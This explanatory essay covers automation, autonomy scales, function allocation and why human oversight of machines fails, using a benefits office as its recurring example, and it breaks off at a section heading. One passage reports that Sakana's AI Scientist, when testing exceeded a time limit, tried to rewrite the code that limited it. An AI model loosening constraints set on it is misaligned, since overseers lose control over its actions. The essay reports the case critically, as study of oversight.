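# Automating work that calls for human judgement: where automation ends and autonomy begins, how to divide tasks safely, and why human oversight fails

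## What it means to hand a task to a machine

Automation is the use of a machine to do work that a person used to do or could do. It includes factory robots and autopilots, as well as more everyday technology. *Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)* (Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz, 2021), a redraft of guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, gives the examples of cash machines, software that corrects typing errors, and brakes that act before the driver does. The field of human factors studies the fit between people and equipment, including automated machines. Its researchers first worked on displays and controls, in the years after the Second World War. Once computers could run a process by themselves, the researchers turned to studying the people who now supervised the computers.

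Definitions of automation usually start from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley, which describes it as a machine, usually a computer, carrying out a function "that was previously carried out by a human". A function here is one separable piece of a job. The FAA's design standard *HF-STD-001B* closely follows the paper, defining automation as "the independent accomplishment of a function by a device or system" where a human formerly did it.

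Both definitions depend on what people used to do, not on how the machine works, so people tend to stop calling a device automation as time passes. Lifts once had operators, and New Hampshire Public Radio's *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism* (2015) covers the public's unease when the operators went. Today, hardly anyone who presses a lift button thinks of it as handing a task to a machine.

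The definitions also leave out machines that do things nobody ever did by hand. *Automation*, a textbook chapter on human–computer interaction, covers these by adding functions that a person "conceivably could" carry out. In *Automation in Aviation*, Gawron (2019) traces other definitions from "replacement of man by machine" in 1956 to a 1991 version that requires a process to run without human intervention. The 1991 version fits awkwardly with systems that only recommend and then wait for a person, which make up a large part of what offices now buy. The relative definition is also useful in practice because it makes designers ask what the person was doing, including work that no job description mentions. In *Human Factors and Automation Interaction*, Abbott asks her colleagues at the FAA how anyone can automate what pilots do if nobody knows all the ways in which they make a flight safe.

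### The parts of a job

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), as summarised by Gawron, sorted the functions a machine can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it. A clerk who decides claims for help with the rent does all four, which in plainer words are noticing, diagnosing, choosing and acting.

The clerk first notices that a claim has come in, that a payslip is missing, and that £400 reaches the claimant's bank account every month from somebody the form does not mention. The clerk then diagnoses the case by working out what the £400 is, which might be wages, a loan from a sister or rent from a lodger. Next, the clerk chooses whether to grant the claim, refuse it, ask for more evidence or pass it to the fraud team. Finally, the clerk acts by sending the letter and any payment.

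Much of the work of processing a benefit claim follows rules. The form has required fields, the income limit is a number, and once the facts are established, the sum payable is arithmetic. Other parts call for judgement, which means choosing what to do where no rule settles the matter. Suppose a claimant shares a flat with a former partner, and the benefit depends on whether they live as a couple. Regulations can list what to consider (shared bills, shared meals, who sleeps where), but the clerk must still decide whether the evidence shows that they do. Once the clerk has decided that, the rules determine what happens to the claim. The same step can follow a rule for one claim and require judgement for another. For example, applying a deadline usually means following a rule, but it requires judgement when a claimant missed the deadline because they were in hospital.

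That line used to mark fairly well what a computer could take over. It no longer does, because a language model, an AI system that produces text, can process the whole file and return a reasoned answer on the former partners within seconds. The remaining difference is in how the work can be checked. A second clerk can prove an arithmetic error by redoing the sum, but when the machine classes two people as a couple, the clerk can only make another judgement and compare the two.

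An office can automate one of the four functions and leave the others alone. The FAA's standard uses "information automation" for gathering, filtering and combining data, which covers noticing and some of the diagnosing. "Decision aids" narrow the options or suggest one, and "control automation" carries out the action. According to Abbott, information automation is the fastest-growing kind in cockpits, so a machine may have shaped what the pilot knows before anyone makes a decision.

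### From doing the work to watching it

When a machine takes over several functions together, the clerk goes from deciding claims to watching software decide them. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) calls this supervisory control, in which a person starts, monitors and adjusts a process that otherwise runs automatically. The name comes from how managers supervise staff. A manager gives general directions, and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary.

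Strictly speaking, the term applies when the computer runs its own feedback loop, sensing the state of things, acting, sensing the result and acting again, with no more than blanket authorisation from the supervisor. Sheridan and Hennessy also allow a looser sense, in which the computer condenses data for display or expands a short command into detailed actions, without a feedback loop. The two can look alike to the supervisor, because everything the supervisor sees and does passes through the computer in both cases.

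The supervisor repeats a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene when necessary, and learn from what happened. In the benefits office, a team leader would decide which claims the software may handle, set its limits, review the day's decisions and pull out any that seem wrong. The supervisor makes small adjustments continually while monitoring. New instructions follow an intervention after some delay, and lessons take longer still to change the plan, perhaps until the end of a quarter. In a statement published by HFES, the professional society for human factors, Sheridan lists six steps, adding diagnosis before intervention. Diagnosis matters in office work because a team leader who sees an odd refusal has to work out whether the software, the data or the claimant is at fault before stepping in.

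Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example of supervising a machine is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" to stop the doors from closing. The operator doesn't need to understand the machine to do this. Most supervised systems are too complex for one person to follow everything that happens in them, so the supervisor depends on what the designers chose to display. Bainbridge (1983) thought it ironic that the more advanced a control system is, the more important its human operator may be.

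Supervisors also differ in how much power they have over each action, which is commonly described by their position relative to "the loop". A person is in the loop if nothing happens until they approve it, as when no letter leaves the benefits office before the clerk clicks "send". A person is on the loop if the machine acts but they can step in, as when refusals go out at five o'clock unless somebody stops them. A person is out of the loop if the machine acts and they take no part, so the office first hears of a bad refusal when the claimant appeals. Gawron reports much the same division from an experiment by Endsley and Kiris in 1995, in which the human had to concur with the system, could only veto it, or did nothing.

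Cardosi and colleagues reprint a 1978 scale with finer gradations. At one level, the system allows the user a limited time to veto an action, and at another, it acts and then informs the user. The length of the veto period can matter more than the label. A clerk who has ten minutes to veto any of two hundred letters is nominally on the loop but doesn't have time to review them properly.

"Out of the loop" has a second meaning that is easy to confuse with the first. *Automation*, a chapter from the 2003 edition of the FAA's design standard, uses the phrase to describe an operator who has lost touch with the minute-to-minute work because tending the automation takes up so much attention. This meaning concerns what the person knows, whereas the three positions concern what the person may do. For example, a clerk can have full power to approve files while knowing very little about what is in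 them.

### Misses and false alarms

An overseer is the person expected to notice and correct a machine's errors. Few overseers can check everything, so they usually rely on some kind of flag to show them where to look. A real problem that isn't flagged is called a miss, and a flag raised when there is no problem is called a false alarm.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 claims contain a serious error. Checking software flags 90 of those 100, along with 5% of the sound claims.

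| | Claim contains an error | Claim is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | 90 (correct alarm) | 495 (false alarm) |
| No flag | 10 (miss) | 9,405 (correct silence) |

The software catches nine errors in ten, but the clerk who opens the 585 flagged claims finds an error in only 90 of them, or two in every thirteen. This share is low because the base rate, the share of all claims that have an error, is only 1%. If *b* is the base rate, *h* the share of errors that the software flags and *f* the share of error-free claims that it flags, then the share of flags that are right is *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*). If *b* rose to 10% and the software stayed the same, two flags in three would be right.

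The office can also make the software less sensitive. It might then flag only 1% of the sound claims, which would cut false alarms from 495 to 99 but raise missed errors from 10 to 30. Which setting is better depends on how much worse a missed error is than a wasted check, and engineering alone can't settle that. The FAA warns designers against trying to eliminate misses regardless of how many false alarms result, because people who hear mostly false alarms come to ignore them or switch them off (the "cry-wolf" effect). It also advises telling users that false alarms are inevitable when the condition is rare.

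The table also applies to the overseer. Letting a wrong decision through is a miss, and overturning a right one is a false alarm. The catch rate, the share of the machine's errors that the overseer stops, measures only the left-hand column, so an overseer who rejected every decision would score 100%. Base rates matter here too. As a machine improves, its errors become rarer, and a larger share of the overseer's objections will be mistaken even if the overseer is just as good at telling right decisions from wrong ones. All of this is true even without complacency, the habit of checking a machine less often than its failures warrant.

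### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley sorted the ways in which people deal with automation into four patterns, and their names for them have stuck.

Use, in their sense, means that operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. An airline crew that engages the autopilot for the cruise and lands by hand is using it. The FAA's standard leaves the final choice with the operator. Office workers often can't switch the automation off. A clerk whose screen already shows a recommendation can follow or overrule it, but cannot choose to work without it.

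Misuse is relying on automation so much that monitoring fails or decisions become biased. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

Disuse is neglecting automation or using too little of it. In Lee and See's example, some paper mill operators rejected the automatic controllers, which undermined their potential benefit. Parasuraman and Riley attribute most disuse to false alarms, and often to designers who set the alarm threshold without considering the base rate. The word "disuse" sounds like criticism of the operator, which is not always fair. It can be sensible to use only part of a badly designed automated system, and the FAA's standard acknowledges that experts under pressure sometimes cope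 this way.

Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people around it, whose role becomes whatever the machine leaves over. A 1985 Swedish study by Harms-Ringdahl, which Gawron describes, fits the pattern, though it predates the term. It covered accidents involving machines with control systems, and a quarter of them happened while a worker was correcting a deviation such as stuck material. That figure alone doesn't show that clearing a jam is riskier than other tasks, because it doesn't account for how long workers spent on each. The study's four case histories are more informative. Workers had to make the corrections fast to keep production going, with poor information about the state of the machine, and some had to invent the procedure themselves. Abuse can also lead to misuse and disuse, so an operator who trusts a machine too much or too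 little may be reacting to a decision that designers or managers made years earlier.

### The decisions, in order

The FAA's standard tells designers to settle the goals of the system first and only then to define its functions. For work that calls for judgement, the decisions after that come in roughly this order:

1. What kind of system is it? This includes its autonomy: how far it can cope without help, and how far it may choose its own actions without asking.
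2. Which functions go to the machine and which stay with people, and does any law or principle reserve some of them for a person?
3. Would the machine alone, a person alone, or a person checking the machine do the work best?
4. How far should the automation of each function go, from offering suggestions to acting without approval?
5. How will the overseers behave after months in which the machine has nearly always been right?
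6. When the machine fails, who takes over, how much warning will they have, and will they still be able to do the work?
7. How will the organisation test the whole arrangement, people included, both when the machine works and when it fails?

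## Telling automation from autonomy

Suppose the benefits office buys software that drafts decisions on claims, and the supplier advertises it as autonomous. People draw the line between automation and autonomy in at least three places, so whether the word fits depends on whom the office asks.

Engineers often distinguish automation from autonomy by whether a system follows a fixed rule or chooses its own means. *Autonomy*, an overview from the engineers' professional body IEEE, describes an automated system as one that runs a set procedure when defined inputs trigger it and works properly only in the conditions its programmers foresaw. An autonomous system works out which actions suit its current goals and adjusts when circumstances change. Engineers can test a fixed procedure exhaustively, but they can't list in advance everything that a system choosing its own means might do.

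According to EU Drone Port's *JARUS Methodology for Evaluation of Automation*, JARUS, an international group of drone regulators, wants to reserve the word "autonomy" for systems that operate entirely without human intervention. Many current drones don't meet that definition.

Philosophers usually use "autonomy" to mean the ability to set one's own goals. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) start from that sense in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* and borrow a three-level scale from Zeigler (1990). A system at the first level achieves objectives set for it, one at the second adapts to changes in its environment, and one at the third develops its own objectives. They count an AI system as fully autonomous only if it is at the third level and no responsible person oversees it.

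These tests disagree about ordinary machines. A thermostat is automation by the first test because it follows a fixed rule, but autonomous by the second because it runs all winter with nobody touching it. Claims software built on a language model is autonomous by the first test if it works out how to assess a file, but not by the second if a clerk must approve each letter before it is sent, and neither system sets its own goals.

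Definitions of an AI agent differ in the same way. An AI agent is roughly an AI system that takes a goal, plans the steps and carries them out with software tools. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which is about working without help. It also gives Anthropic's, which is about language models directing their own processes and use of tools, so the test is who chooses the means.

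### What a machine can manage and what it may decide

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, trace much of the confusion to two everyday senses of "autonomy". One is self-sufficiency, the ability to take care of oneself, as when an elderly person can live alone. The other is self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, as in an autonomous region. A machine can have one without the other, since an organisation may forbid it to do work it is capable of, or let it do work beyond its abilities.

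Plotting one against the other gives four corners:

| | The machine may decide little | The machine may decide a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **It copes with little** | Burden: people do most of the work | Over-trust |
| **It copes with a lot** | Under-reliance | People may struggle to understand it |

In this scheme, over-trust means letting a machine operate more freely than its abilities justify. The benefits office would be over-trusting if it tested the software on claimants who live alone and then let it refuse claims from people who share a flat with a former partner.

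Under-reliance means that practice or policy holds back a machine that could do the work. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of NASA's early Mars rovers, which a large team of engineers micromanaged because a failure would have been so expensive. This was not obviously a mistake. Nobody can go to Mars to pull a rover out of the sand, and holding a machine back is simply caution until it has shown that it can cope. The label is fair only when people ignore good evidence that the machine is competent.

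Both errors resemble the misuse and disuse that Parasuraman and Riley described, but people other than operators can commit them. A manager can build over-trust into the software's configuration before any clerk uses it.

A machine that copes well and has wide freedom creates a different problem if it doesn't show people what it is doing or about to do. People can't work alongside it even when it is performing well, and they find it hard to step in when it isn't. Woods, one of the four authors, calls such machines "strong silent automation".

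Self-sufficiency also depends on the surroundings. A home thermostat works well in a hallway but wouldn't work outdoors in Antarctica. Bradshaw and colleagues make the same point about a Navy SEAL, whom most people would consider highly autonomous but who depends on a team, which in turn depends on the rest of the Navy. The claim that a system is autonomous is therefore incomplete without the conditions in which it holds.

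### Delegating discretion

Self-directedness covers everything from switching on a boiler to deciding how to analyse an experiment. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) distinguish delegated action from delegated discretion. Delegated action is the performance of a task, as when drivers leave part of their safety to an airbag. Delegated discretion is the judgement about what procedure to follow. People who give an AI agent a goal delegate both, often without noticing that they have delegated discretion.

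Passi and Singh studied a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. Researchers might write in a published paper that they "removed outliers", which can involve a good deal of judgement about which measurements were errors and how much variation the result could tolerate. A scientist who gives the analysis to an agent also hands over those judgements. In the benefits office, a team leader might tell an agent to clear the overdue claims. If a claim is missing a payslip, the agent could write to the claimant or refuse the claim for lack of evidence. Either would clear the claim, and the team leader didn't say which to prefer.

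Passi and Singh call the gap between what a user asks for and what an agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". One of their examples is The AI Scientist, a system that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. Users could limit how long an experiment ran. When experiments went over the limit during testing, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, although it should have tried to make the experiments run faster. Writing code was part of its job, but the testers had not meant to let it choose to rewrite the code that constrained it. A list of permitted actions might not have prevented this, because permission to edit code covers both speeding up an experiment and extending its time limit.

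### Scales for cars and for AI agents

The best-known scale is SAE International's standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Its six levels depend on who steers and controls speed, who watches the road, and who deals with a failure.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | At most warns or intervenes briefly | All the driving |
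| 1: Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Everything else, and supervises |
| 2: Partial | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout and responds |
| 3: Conditional | Does all the driving in stated conditions | Need not watch, but must take over on request |
| 4: High | Does all the driving in stated conditions and handles failures | Nothing; may sleep |
| 5: Full | Does the same wherever a typical driver could drive | Nothing; may sleep |

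The stated conditions, or "operational design domain", can include types of road, weather, light and speed. The level applies to the feature in use, so the same car might offer Level 2 on the motorway and Level 4 when it parks itself.

The manufacturer assigns a driving feature's SAE level according to what it designed the feature to do. SAE International considers it impossible to specify tests that would conclusively establish a level. A person who falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature is still responsible for taking over, and a Level 4 prototype does not drop to Level 2 because a test driver is supervising it. The levels therefore set out duties and do not indicate how well the car drives or whether the person is awake.

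*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) applies a similar idea to AI agents, with five levels named after the user's role. It illustrates the levels with one agent, whose model, tools and surroundings stay the same, and one request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

At the lowest level the user is an operator, who plans the research while the agent suggests search terms or completes lines of code. A collaborator edits the agent's plan, divides up the work and can take over any part of it. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and does the work but asks for the user's views along the way. The consultant can pause it and request changes but may be unable to take control. The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck, for example because it needs a password, or to request approval for something consequential.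 An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues conclude from this that autonomy can be a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. They also propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given set of tools in a given environment.

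Their suggested test for assigning a level is less convincing. An evaluator first runs the agent with no help, then adds more user involvement each round until the agent passes. But an agent can fail the first round because it is incompetent or because its designers made it stop and ask. The test would give both kinds of agent the same level, which mixes up the two properties the scale was supposed to keep apart.

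### Whether levels are worth having

A year before Bradshaw and colleagues published their article, a Defense Science Board task force advised the Pentagon to stop using levels of autonomy altogether. The task force argued in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that a mission consists of many functions, several of which may run at once, each with its own division of labour between person and computer. A drone may hold its course unaided while a person examines every image it sends back. A single level for that drone would misdescribe one function or the other. EU Drone Port mentions "follow-me" mode, in which sensing the person, controlling the flight and responding to obstacles can each be at a different level.

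The levels aren't reliably in order either. Bradshaw and colleagues point out that it is often unclear which of two actions is "higher", and that a machine can be low on self-sufficiency but high on self-directedness, which a single number can't record. In J3016's own example, airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, yet a Level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather needs much more capable technology.

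On practical grounds, the task force objected that the armed services had turned levels into roadmaps. The roadmaps mostly drew on Sheridan's scale from the 1970s, which described how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment. Programmes that treated the scale as a series of stages to advance through concentrated on more sophisticated machines and neglected the people working with them. The task force blames this for brittle designs that needed extra staff. Its conclusion rests on expert judgement, as it did not compare programmes that used levels with programmes that didn't. Bradshaw and colleagues agreed, but they were responding to the task force's report, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

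Defenders of scales can accept most of this. SAE International calls its own levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers are only names and Level 4 is not better than Level 3. It also rules out fractions such as 2.5, because they would blur who is responsible for what. The standard's stated purposes include clarifying the driver's role and helping lawmakers decide what a law should cover. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a tenth-anniversary review, describes how a common vocabulary for engineers grew to include people's roles. The US Department of Transportation used the six levels in its federal policy on automated vehicles, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking.

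The two sides largely have different uses of levels in mind. A driver needs to know whether it is all right to read a book, and at Level 3 it is, as long as the driver is ready to take over. The Defense Science Board's proposed replacement is a framework for examining a design by rank of user, phase of mission and trade-off. That may well help a designer, but it would be no use to the driver. The objection to levels holds when they are used to measure progress or ability, or when a whole system is given a single level. It is much weaker when a level specifies who must do what for a single function.

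EU Drone Port shows what such a scale looks like for a drone's airspeed:

- At Level 0, the pilot works the throttle with no measurement of airspeed.
- At Level 1, the system displays the speed and its limits.
- At Level 2, the pilot commands a speed and the machine adjusts the throttle.
- At Level 3, the machine chooses the speed while the pilot supervises.
- At Level 4, it alerts the pilot only if the speed passes a preset limit.
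- At Level 5, nobody expects the pilot to monitor or intervene.

### How European and American rules define autonomy

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses autonomy to help define what counts as an AI system. Its definition covers machine-based systems that operate with "varying levels of autonomy", which the Act's preamble explains as some independence from human involvement and some capability to operate without human intervention. The bar is low enough that software that only recommends a decision can meet the definition, because recommendations are among the outputs it lists. The preamble's explanation also doesn't distinguish something like self-directedness from something like self-sufficiency.

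American weapons policy defines autonomy by particular functions. The Department of Defense issued its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. The 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without "further intervention by a human operator". A missile that steers itself towards a target chosen by a person is therefore semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its steering. A weapon that chooses its own targets is autonomous even if an operator is watching and could override it. JARUS would not call this second weapon autonomous, because a person can still intervene.

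Neither approach has settled the matter. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* criticizes people for routinely confusing semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous weapons. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026) from CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS wants the definition to count the chain of software behind a strike as a weapon system in its own right.

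The American method is easier to apply in an office. The benefits office could call its software autonomous if, once switched on, it can refuse a claim without a clerk. A clerk would understand that definition immediately, but it has the weakness CSIS is worried about, because software that decides which evidence the clerk sees would not count as autonomous even though it influences every refusal.

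### Five questions to ask instead

An organisation can avoid much of this argument by asking about the particular system:

1. Who sets the goal?
2. Who picks the means?
3. What may the system do without asking?
4. Can it widen its own scope?
5. Can somebody stop it in time?

Typical answers for four systems look like this:

| | Thermostat | Aircraft autopilot | Robotaxi | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
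| **Goal** | The householder sets it | The crew set it | The passenger or fleet operator sets it | The user sets it, often in a sentence |
| **Means** | The designer fixed them | The designer fixed them for each mode | The system picks lane, speed and gaps | The agent picks files, tools and method |
| **Without asking** | Switch the heating on and off | Move the controls to hold course and height | Drive within its stated conditions | Whatever its permissions allow |
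| **Wider scope** | No | No | Not by design | Possibly, if it can edit its own limits |
| **Stopping** | Easy | Easy, if the crew notice a problem | Usually possible, perhaps after a delay | Too late if one step does the harm |

The thermostat and the autopilot have plenty of freedom to act but almost no discretion. An autopilot may make thousands of small adjustments in a flight without approval, all to follow a course the crew selected.

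A robotaxi has discretion over how to drive, and SAE International notes that in a ride-hailing fleet, software may also handle timing, routes and even destinations, in line with purposes a dispatcher has defined. In a car with no driver controls, passengers may have an emergency lever that makes the car either find a safe place to stop or stop in its path. A Level 4 car with driver controls may delay handing them over. For instance, it may first leave a tight high-speed convoy, because a human driver might not be able to keep such small gaps safely.

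The coding agent is the hardest to describe because the answers depend on its settings. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on the available tools. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy. One with many tools that keeps checking with its user is the reverse. Answering the third question therefore requires listing both the agent's tools and the points at which it must ask its user. The fourth question matters much more here than for the other three systems, because the limits on a coding agent are often themselves software. An off-switch also helps only if someone realises in time that they should press it.

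All five questions concern how self-directed a system is. Only evidence from the conditions in which it will be used can show whether it works well enough. A miscalibrated thermostat that overheats the house gets the same five answers as an accurate one.

### When the name promises too much

SAE International advises against calling driving systems "autonomous" or "self-driving". Some people use "autonomous" only for Level 5 and others use it for every level, while some American state laws apply it to about Level 3 and above. The word also obscures whether a car relies on communication with outside systems, in which case SAE International would call it cooperative. "Self-driving" can mean that no driver is present, that a driver is present but not driving, or that the system is doing some part of the driving. SAE International bases its advice on how people use the terms and gives no figures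 for how many drivers are misled by them.

A misleading name could still lead to over-trust. For years Tesla sold a feature called "Full Self-Driving" that required the driver to keep watching the road, which is what Level 2 means. A driver who believed the name would stop watching, the one job the design left to them. A wrong label can also mislead people who never drive. SAE International considers it wrong to call a low-speed Level 4 shuttle in a city centre "fully automated", because someone who can't drive and relies on that description would find that the shuttle doesn't replace a car outside the centre.

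Companies sometimes promise that users will stay in control of AI agents. Passi and Singh quote OpenAI's 2025 announcement of an agent mode for ChatGPT, which assured users that "you're always in control". They reply that a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over. Others hesitated to give an agent any instructions because they didn't know how far it would go.

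That hesitation is a form of under-reliance, and the Defense Science Board found something similar among military leaders. Some of them pictured computers taking uncontrolled action when they heard the word "autonomy", and in some cases this held back systems that worked. An inflated name can therefore make cautious people avoid a machine and lead others to stop watching it. SAE International's preferred wording, "Level 2 driving automation system-engaged vehicle", is too clumsy for marketing, but a supplier can be accurate in plainer English. For example, it could tell the benefits office that its system "drafts refusals for a clerk to check and send", which is more informative than calling it "autonomous".

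## Deciding which functions to hand over

Once the benefits office knows what kind of system it has bought, it still has to decide which parts of a claim the system should handle. Engineers call this function allocation. They go through a job one function at a time and assign each to a person, a machine or both. The best-known guide is a list of eleven statements from 1951.

### The 1951 list

The psychologist Paul Fitts and nine colleagues drew up the Fitts list for a US National Research Council report on air navigation and traffic control. It names six things that people did better than the machines of the day and five that machines did better. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, de Winter and Dodou (2011) write that the list, taken literally, means automating whatever the machine does better and giving people the rest.

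The machines' strengths were fast and forceful responses to control signals, routine repetition, deduction and calculation, doing many things at once, and storing information briefly before erasing it completely. The human strengths have mostly not lasted:

| People did this better in 1951 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Overturned, mostly by better sensors |
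| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Overturned for many tasks, such as recognising faces |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Overturned for much of the work done on a computer |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Overturned, though language models sometimes "recall" things that are false |
| Reasoning inductively, from examples to a general rule | Overturned; machine learning does exactly this |
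| Exercising judgement | Disputed |

Some of these changes predate language models. De Winter and Dodou reported in 2011 that computers already beat people at chess and, in some conditions, at recognising faces and reading lips. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission have since reviewed 123 sources on function allocation. Their review, *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the two-column list may no longer have a role in allocating tasks.

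Nearly all the papers in that review that dealt with keeping people in the loop left the decision to a person. Dickerson and colleagues say this is because machines can't yet exercise judgement. But their year-by-year count of the papers stops in about 2021, before language models began doing this kind of work. People may still be the right ones to decide, but the claim that machines can't is no longer a safe reason for it.

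The machines' column has changed too. In 1963 Jordan, another critic of the list, summed up the contrast by calling people flexible but inconsistent, and machines consistent but wholly inflexible. A language model is flexible, but it may answer the same question differently at different times. An office that replaces rule-based software with a language model could lose some consistency.

Fitts and colleagues were more careful than the list's reputation suggests. They cautioned that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do. They also doubted that people could monitor a complex automatic machine and take over when it broke down, and they wanted people to have active roles. Fitts later called the attempt to make a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

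De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list as a theory that predicts what engineers automate. It does that fairly well, since engineers usually automate routine work first. But a designer needs to know what engineers *should* automate, and predicting what they do automate doesn't help with that.

### Why comparing people with machines isn't enough

Jordan accepted the facts in the list but objected to comparing people with machines. He argued that once designers describe a person's work in the terms they use for machines, they can generally build a machine that does it better, and then "we do not really need him any more". Jordan thought people and machines complement each other, so designers should work out how each can make up for the other's weaknesses.

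De Winter and Dodou reply that the list credits people with abilities that nobody can describe mechanically, such as inductive reasoning. That reply is much less convincing now. If designers only compare people with machines, they will hand over another function with every advance in AI, including functions that kept people able to do the others. For example, a benefits clerk who reads files all day also learns which landlords write dubious letters. No list of functions includes that knowledge, and the clerk stops acquiring it when software does the reading.

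Many designers skip the comparison and automate whatever they can. Gawron reports that in 1976 Edwards found a tendency in aircraft to automate subsystems wherever possible, "irrespective of desirability". People then get the remaining functions, as in the pattern Parasuraman and Riley called abuse. *Requirements for effective function allocation* (Feigh and Pritchett, 2014) calls this leftover allocation.

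The tasks left to people after automation tend to be the hard ones. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the "classic" approach as leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, which designers find hardest to automate. In a talk covered by the Volpe Center's *Rethinking the Human-Autonomy Architecture* (2017), Pritchett said that airline pilots fly by hand for only two to seven minutes of an average flight, and that the tasks left to people are becoming rarer and more difficult. The remaining tasks may not form a sensible job either. A clerk might get the illegible payslips, the angry phone calls and whatever the software couldn't classify, which have nothing in common that would help in dealing with any of them.

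Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject the whole method. (MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at", is a nickname for the list.) They argue that automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so a machine can't take over part of a person's job and leave the rest as it was. Critics call the belief that it can the substitution myth. Dekker and Woods would rather ask how to make people and machines "get along together". Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018), in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, make the same point about soldiers, who get new tasks instead of fewer because they must monitor the technology and coordinate with it.

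*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) retells a hospital example from a 1996 study by Cook and Woods. Operating teams got new equipment for monitoring patients on a heart-lung machine. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, technicians had to plug in the cables, label every channel, zero the sensors, assign the channels to a particular window and call that window up before each operation. Staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although somebody had to rebuild it every time. A designer who had only compared how well people and monitors measure blood pressure would have missed this setup work.

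Somebody still has to decide who does what. De Winter and Dodou complain that theories of partnership between people and machines give no guidance on whether to automate a given function. They cite Lintern, who thought engineers wouldn't listen to anyone who dropped the question. The two sides are easier to reconcile than their tone suggests. A designer can assign the functions, then list the setup, monitoring and coordination this creates, and assign that work too. If the new work is more than anyone can do, the first assignment was wrong.

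### What later authors put in the list's place

Feigh and Pritchett build that extra step into their method. They distinguish taskwork, the functions that achieve the goal, from teamwork, the coordination needed because the taskwork is divided. They set requirements that any acceptable allocation must meet, rather than looking for the best one. Each person or machine must be able to perform each of its assigned functions, and all of them together, including the teamwork. The coordination must be manageable, and the division must suit the way the work unfolds over time. Finally, designers should choose the allocation deliberately, before they build software that is expensive to change.

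An allocation that works for each function separately can still fail when the functions are combined. Feigh and Pritchett give the example of an air traffic controller who reroutes a flight. The crew have to reprogram the autopilot while answering the controller and finding new charts. They can do each task, and the autopilot saves them work on average, but here it adds work at one of the busiest moments. A companion paper, *Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014), proposes measures for eight such problems, including workload, interruptions and incoherent sets of duties, and demonstrates the measures on a simulated airliner descent.

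Roth, Sushereba and Militello (2019) recommend that designers carry out four activities rather than follow a single method: analyse what the work demands, try different ways of distributing it, examine how people and machines will depend on one another in normal and abnormal conditions, and weigh the options against each other. Ernst, Militello and Roth applied a later version to the crew of a planned US Army reconnaissance aircraft. They criticise older methods for underestimating the work of supervising automation, as Dekker and Woods had.

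Dickerson and colleagues point out that the laws of physics can also perform a safety function in a nuclear plant, an option the 1951 list left out. When a tube bursts in a steam generator, automation normally shuts the reactor down, with an operator as backup. The operator follows a procedure to isolate the damaged generator. Meanwhile, natural circulation keeps water moving over the fuel without anyone having to control it. Designers in other fields can similarly remove a hazard so that neither a person nor a machine has to catch it.

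All these methods take more effort than reading down a two-column list, and they end with designers weighing options. About 39% of the sources that Dickerson and colleagues reviewed were purely qualitative, and only about a quarter were quantitative. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, saw little progress on the problem in more than 60 years, which probably helps explain why designers still cite the list.

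### Six questions about safety

When a wrong action could hurt somebody, a few considerations should outweigh the others, and a high average score for the machine doesn't settle any of them.

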